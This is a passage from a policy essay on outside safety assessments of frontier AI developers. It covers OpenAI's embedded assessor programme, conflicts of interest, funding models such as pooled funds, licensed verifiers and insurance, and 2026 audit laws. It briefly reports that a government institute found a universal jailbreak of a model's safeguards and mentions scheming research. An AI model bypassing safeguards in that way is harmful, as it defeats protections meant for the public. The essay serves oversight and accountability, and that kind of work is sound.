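Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it finds. If the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo cannot report what the engineer said, only that OpenAI declined an attestation and that Apollo's conclusions about monitoring are weaker as a result.

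The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees can be mistaken or may describe a project they know only from gossip, and a company should not have to see such remarks published as facts about itself. The rule also lets an assessor use a conversation as a lead, which is often the conversation's main value.

Readers will find it hard to interpret OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement. Suppose that 60% of the statements Apollo wants to publish are true, and that OpenAI confirms half of the true ones and none of the false ones. Of every 100 statements, it then declines to confirm 30 true ones and 40 false ones. A statement it declines to confirm has only a 43% chance of being true, so it would be a mistake to treat every refusal as an admission that the statement is true. If OpenAI also formally denied every false statement, only true ones would go unanswered, and readers could infer much more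 from a refusal. OpenAI could still have a legitimate reason to keep some of the true statements confidential.

The procedure can also put the employee at risk, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard when it asks for an attestation. If only a few people knew about the gap in monitoring and OpenAI had chosen which of them Apollo could meet, the company might easily guess the source.

### Is the access "employee-like"?

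Critics said that the November terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the assessors' narrow scopes. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

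Von Arx values interviews because employees can point out what assessors have missed, but how likely that is depends on who is interviewed. Suppose OpenAI has 500 relevant employees, ten of them know about a particular problem, and the assessors can interview 20. If the assessors chose at random, they would have about a one-in-three chance of interviewing someone who knew. A company that chose the interviewees itself could raise that chance by sending people who knew, or hide the problem by sending none of them. Apollo's right to suggest names helps only if Apollo already has some idea of who might know.

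OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people it has not yet approved and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, including those most important for checking safety claims.

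Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and picked credible assessors, but he thinks it does not keep Altman's promise, citing the short engagements and restricted conversations. He also notes that OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under September's White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

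The critics are right if "employee-like" is given its plain meaning, because employees don't usually need permission to talk to a colleague about work. However, employees at a large company cannot see everything either, and Apollo Research itself shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical.

How much the gap matters depends on the purpose of the assessment. Apollo may be able to check an agreed claim about particular models using an agreed set of records. Narrow access is a bigger handicap in a search for unforeseen problems, because OpenAI would have to define the scope without knowing what there was to find. METR's work on OpenAI's largest training run is closest to such a search. METR can decide what to look for, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour.

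### The dismissed researchers

Before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had been closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators. All three later said the company was retreating from its promise of employee-like access. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni wrote that outside assessors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, and that he had asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed after Altman's public commitment.

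According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the employees had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He does not take a position on whether the dismissals were justified. A company is entitled to enforce its confidentiality rules, and an employee who decides alone what outsiders may see could reveal secrets unrelated to safety. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing people for being too open. The three former employees are in a dispute with the company and may have reason to describe its terms unfavourably, but anyone can compare their complaint about access with the terms themselves.

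Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors, especially those who aren't sure what they may say. The open letter's call for protection from retaliation would help little if it covered only assessors, because assessors have to get much of the information they need from staff.

### Which assessments can affect a release

An assessment is most likely to change a release if the assessor reports early enough for the developer to respond before launch. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and in six hours found a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses them for harmful requests in general. OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. It said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But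 the institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public has only OpenAI's word that the changes were enough.

An assessor can also refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research declined to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research*. Anthropic released the model anyway. A refusal can warn the public, but it stops a release only if the developer or a regulator has made the assessment a condition of release.

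METR and Goodfire may influence OpenAI's models earlier, because both will study training while the company can still correct a problem or abandon a version. Their findings could affect a release months before it is announced. Goodfire is especially well placed because it works directly with OpenAI's researchers, though outsiders may find it hard to tell what its work changed. The public will learn more from Apollo's two reports, which cover training and use inside the company, but OpenAI has not made any launch depend on them.

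The assessors can influence a release decision most directly through OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Infobae reports that the committee can read the full reports and speak to the assessors. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* says OpenAI had earlier given the committee the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. Evidence that the public never sees could therefore still stop a launch. But the committee is part of the organisation it oversees, and outsiders would have to trust its judgement.

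Only Transluce plans to study the release decision itself. It and OpenAI intend to run a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions. To judge whether bad results ever stop a launch, Transluce would need to look at models that OpenAI held back as well as those it released. Under the terms of its first assessment, Transluce could not tell the public what it learned about the models held back, because they would still be internal.

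## Who could choose and pay assessors instead?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the outside assessors they gave access to in late 2026, and OpenAI paid two of its four. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed that someone else choose the assessors, pay them, or both. Most of these arrangements reduce the developer's influence over the assessor but add another party with its own interests. The public suffers most of the harm when an assessor misses a danger, so the fourth column lists who else loses.

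| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who else loses from a missed danger | Interest that remains or enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and conflict rules | Developer | Developer | Assessor, through its reputation | Hope of repeat work |
| Licensed IVOs | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | IVO, if it loses its licence | Competition for developers' business |
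| Assignment from a pooled fund | Fund administrator | All developers, through a compulsory fee | Assessor, through future assignments | The administrator's budget and favourites |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Institute and its ministers | The aims of its political masters |
| Philanthropy | Donor and assessor, if the developer grants access | Donors | Assessor and donor, through their reputations | The donor's convictions |
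| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Insurer, up to the policy limit | Indifference to losses above the limit |

### Rules for assessors whom developers hire

The smallest change is to let developers keep hiring assessors but regulate the contract. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, assessors must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internals. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Kalkar and colleagues report that Stosz and colleagues, who wrote the standard, would bar people from assessing a company if they or an immediate relative directly hold its shares.

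The frontier auditing proposal of January 2026 covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot shop for a favourable auditor. They would also grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. The first matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Readers could see from the grade how far the assessor had to take the developer's word.

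Assessors can easily obey a ban on shareholdings, but a limit on how much of their revenue comes from one client is harder to meet in such a concentrated industry. With a 15% limit, an assessor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients. It could take on other customers, but it would then have less time for the work that needs its rarest skills.

Disclosure helps readers discount a report, but it doesn't show how much to discount it. Assessors also can't disclose loyalties they don't notice in themselves, like those of the forensic experts who scored offenders for opposite sides. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors to their proposal work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they too have an interest in the market it would create.

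### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or approves to assess AI developers. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the best-known version, Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which the state sets safety outcomes and developers must buy oversight from competing private regulators. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and competition should keep their standards current.

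The Institute objects that developers would typically select and pay the IVO. IVOs would then compete to offer what developers value, which may be an easy assessment if a developer is in a hurry. The threat of losing a licence deters poor work only if somebody discovers it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, an American discussion draft of June 2026, would have weakened another deterrent by protecting IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

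A government could pay the verifiers itself, but it would still have to decide what to reward. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which companies can gain by cutting corners on safety, and both companies and private regulators gradually copy the strategies that have earned the most. In this model, paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour can fail, because companies learn how much effort each regulator makes and behave safely under the thorough ones, which then catch nothing and go unpaid.

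The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism. A thorough audit costs 10 more than a careless one. Careless auditors notice nothing, so developers behave recklessly under them but safely under thorough auditors.

| Payment rule | Thorough auditor's gain | Careless auditor's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for each unsafe developer caught | −10 | 0 |
| 50 always, but forfeited if the government later discovers a missed danger (40% chance) | 40 | 30 |

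Under the first rule, assessors lose money by being thorough, even though their thoroughness makes developers safer. Bova and co-authors recommend the second kind of rule, which they call vigilant incentives. In this example, it works if the government discovers at least 20% of the dangers that assessors miss. The government therefore needs a way to check assessors' work, such as repeat tests or incident reports. In AI, a second team may find a danger that the first missed only because it was luckier, so a rule that punishes every miss would also punish honest assessors.

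### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers no longer choose their assessors or pay them directly. A law would require every developer to pay a fee into a pooled fund. One public-interest body would decide which IVOs are qualified and inspect their work. A separately governed fund administrator would assign the assessments and pay for them. Neither developers nor IVOs would help govern the administrator.

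The fee copies an arrangement in American accounting, where listed companies must help fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. Since 1992, drug companies have also paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Voluntary funds are weaker. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends, but the board relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

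Choosing assessors at random would do most to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Suppose four of five qualified assessors would each have a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model, while the fifth would have a 60% chance. A developer that knows this and can choose its assessor will pick the fifth, giving its unsafe model a 60% chance of passing. A random draw lowers that chance to 28%. If the developer may reject two names without giving a reason, it will reject two strict assessors, and the chance rises to 33%. Kalkar and colleagues would allow a company to challenge an assignment only for a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications.

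Under the proposal, IVOs would bid by submitting an assessment plan. The administrator would first check each plan for technical quality, security and expertise, and only then compare prices. If several bidders qualified, rotation or competition would decide between them. The proposal is not for a pure lottery, because an assessor who is expert in hacking may know little about biology. Random assignment was part of a reform that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest, but the auditors there all took standard measurements and could more easily replace one another.

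The IVO would receive payment at agreed milestones, such as when it delivers evidence that others can inspect. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The administrator would pay without seeing the findings. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto.

An administrator could still favour familiar assessors or avoid those who cause trouble for the companies that supply its budget. To address this, Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms for the people who allocate the work, published rules, annual financial audits, and a public body that approves the fees. Most of these institutions do not yet exist. A fund alone also cannot secure assessors' access to the model and the records, because the developer still holds them.

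### When missing evidence earns a pass

A developer can make a danger harder to find by withholding records. Secrecy helps the developer if the assessor must report either a pass or a failure and passes every model in which it finds no danger. Kalkar and colleagues propose a third finding, "insufficient evidence", so that a developer cannot secure a pass by withholding information.

They cite Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor general credible, complete and timely data on request, which impeded later audits.

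The release example shows what a third finding could change. Its test yields evidence 70% of the time under full access. Suppose that the test always finds nothing when records are withheld.

| Release rule | Chance of release with full access | Chance of release if the developer withholds records |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless the assessor finds danger | 69% | 100% |
| Release only if the assessor finds evidence of safety | 39% | 0% |
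| Release unless the assessor finds danger or lacks evidence it asked for | 69% | 0% |

The first rule rewards secrecy. The second removes that reward but also blocks the 30% of models for which a full test finds no evidence either way. The third distinguishes an assessor who had full access and found nothing from one from whom the developer withheld information. It is no stricter than the first rule towards a developer that cooperates.

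The finding has this effect only if the decision-maker treats it as a reason to withhold the model. A developer that controls its own releases could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence" and launch anyway, though the finding might still worry customers or a court.

Assessors could also abuse the third finding by requesting far more evidence than they need and then blaming the developer for the gaps. Under the proposal, the assessor would record what evidence it needs before testing, and the oversight body would judge whether each request was proportionate. The developer could offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make the final decision in a dispute. The assessor would then list separately what passed, what failed and what it could not assess.

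### Governments and donors

A government institute does not compete for developers' fees, and a law could give it access that developers cannot refuse. But its staff answer to politicians. A government may want quick approvals for the sake of growth, then want its agency to refuse too many releases after an accident, because voters notice a disaster more easily than a useful product that arrived late. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to protect an oversight body from political shifts, funding restrictions and government salary caps. The caps matter because developers compete for the same specialists.

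A publicly funded institute may still be unable to run its own tests. Adan and colleagues studied three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan staff wrote tasks about fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and the researchers found no record of Kenya running a model. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. A country that depends on another's equipment and access may therefore have to accept that country's priorities.

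Donors can pay assessors who want no money from developers. According to Adan and colleagues, a grant gives an assessor control of its resources for the funded period because nobody can withdraw them at will, while a developer's free credits give only partial control. But the assessor needs another grant when the first ends, and donors tend to support work that fits their view of the risks. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and company staff already share social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. Donors from the same circles could further narrow the range of views among assessors, even if they never ask for a particular result.

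Funding from several sources can reduce each funder's influence. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One independent committee oversees its research and another reviews the results. An AI assessor whose funders wanted different answers would find it harder to please them all. But a donor, unlike a government, cannot compel a developer to give assessors access.

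### Insurers with money at risk

The Institute for Law and AI proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of IVOs that developers hire. Before covering a developer, an insurer would have to assess the risk or pay someone else to do it. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own capital, whereas an IVO might lose only its reputation.

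The insurer has no financial stake in damage above the policy limit. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and fixing it before release would cost $50 million. The expected damage is $200 million, so the fix is worthwhile. But if the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to lose only $10 million. It would do better to raise the premium by that amount than to insist on the fix. A rich developer would still have to pay the rest of the claim, but a smaller one might go bankrupt and leave victims without full compensation.

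An insurer could also be too cautious, because it loses only a premium if it refuses to cover a model that would have helped millions of people. After an accident, it also has a reason to argue that the policy does not apply. Insurance, like a developer's own promise of compensation, is likely to work better for frequent, moderate harms than for catastrophes, because insurers have little experience with catastrophes and might not be able to pay for them. Some insurers may not want to insure AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests about excluding these risks from their policies.

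### What the law requires in late 2026

None of the main laws takes the choice of assessor away from developers. They differ in whether a developer needs an assessment at all.

| Measure | Must developers have an outside assessment? | Who chooses and pays? | Can a bad finding stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, if they sign the code | Developer chooses and pays any fee | Yes, if the developer or the European Commission acts on it |
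| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Developer retains the auditor | Not automatically |
| California AB 1405 | No | Developer | No |
| California SB 813 | No | Developer, which may pay market rates | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No, the pilot is voluntary | Typically the developer | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act (a bill) | Yes, the largest developers, every six months | Typically the developer | Depends on the federal overseers who receive it |
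| White House accord | Only as a voluntary promise | Developer | Only if the company acts on it |

The European code, which supplements the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the code commits it not to release the model if the risk is unacceptable. The AI Act also gives the Commission power to have a model restricted or withdrawn. A bad finding can therefore have serious consequences, although the assessor cannot veto a release.

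Illinois has the firmest audit requirement in the United States. Its law requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. Since the developer retains the auditor, the independence rule presumably allows the audit fee but bars other financial ties. Because the audits are annual, a company could release several models between them.

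California's SB 813 became law as Chapter 179 after the governor approved it on 9 September 2026, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists the same outcome. The Institute for Law and AI wrote that the bill had failed, but it was describing an older version, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. Legislators first proposed making certification a defence to liability, then reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and finally removed the presumption.

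Under the final law, a state agency will designate IVOs that demonstrate expertise and independence. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Nobody has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive. That wording doesn't mention the audit's result, so a developer could gain some credit in court just for commissioning an audit.

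The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, these auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and suggest remedies for any deficiencies. Neither law requires an audit, so a company can still be solely responsible for evaluating its own technology, although CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the two laws as designed to prevent this.

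Nine days after signing, Governor Gavin Newsom tried to speed up the process with an executive order that directed the agency to publish its IVO criteria by May 2027 and requested expert advice on placing IVOs inside frontier companies. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for the auditor registry. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bills and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

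Connecticut's pilot allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs, whose verification can help a company in court but doesn't fully protect it. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would go further by making assessments compulsory. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs, and their reports would go to federal overseers.

The White House accord commits its signatories to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Kalkar and colleagues worry that this kind of self-regulation will devalue IVOs. They also describe a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government step in only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could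 kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. The developer would still make the decision when a danger was serious but below that level.

### Are there enough assessors?

The strongest practical objection to compulsory assessment is that too few people can do it. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with developers' staff.

Apollo Research's four-month assessment of one danger at OpenAI takes up to 24 person-months. Two such assessments a year at each of six developers would occupy up to 24 people full time, and covering four dangers would take up to 96. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading laboratories each release a model about every two months. Assessing every release in the same depth would take up to 288 people, nearly three times the technical staff that the UK AI Security Institute reports. Twice-yearly assessments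 of companies therefore look feasible within a few years, but a full assessment of every model does not. If a law required assessments too soon, firms that do only superficial checks could make up the shortfall in assessors.

Delay is a related problem. A four-month assessment that began only when a model was finished would last longer than two release cycles. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, in which evaluators already know the company's systems when a new model arrives. They also suggest template contracts and a dedicated member of staff to help the assessors. These measures save preparation time. They don't prevent delay when the assessor finds a problem that takes months to fix, but assessment is meant to delay release in that case.

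Developers also worry about protecting their secrets, including the model weights, which a thief could copy and run. Charnock and colleagues accept that assessors on site are likely to see more sensitive material than those who test a model remotely. But the company can keep the material on its own machines, supervise the assessors and limit what they take away. Random assignment and rotation add to the risk because more organisations learn how each developer works. An oversight body could vet every eligible assessor beforehand, although a small non-profit might struggle to meet security requirements that a large consultancy could afford.

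Strict conflict rules shrink the pool further. Suppose ten people a year leave six developers to become assessors, in equal numbers from each. A one-year ban on assessing a former employer would exclude fewer than two of them from any one assessment. A permanent ban on everyone who has ever worked for a developer would exclude all ten and everyone who moved in earlier years, and those people may be the best at spotting what a company has left out.

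California's legislators narrowed their restrictions on auditors' employment. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill barred auditors from assessing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The final law excludes only people who were materially responsible for the subject of the audit during the previous year, and it forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. Auditors can therefore accept a job there as soon as the audit ends, and the hope of an offer could influence their report as much as a fee would.
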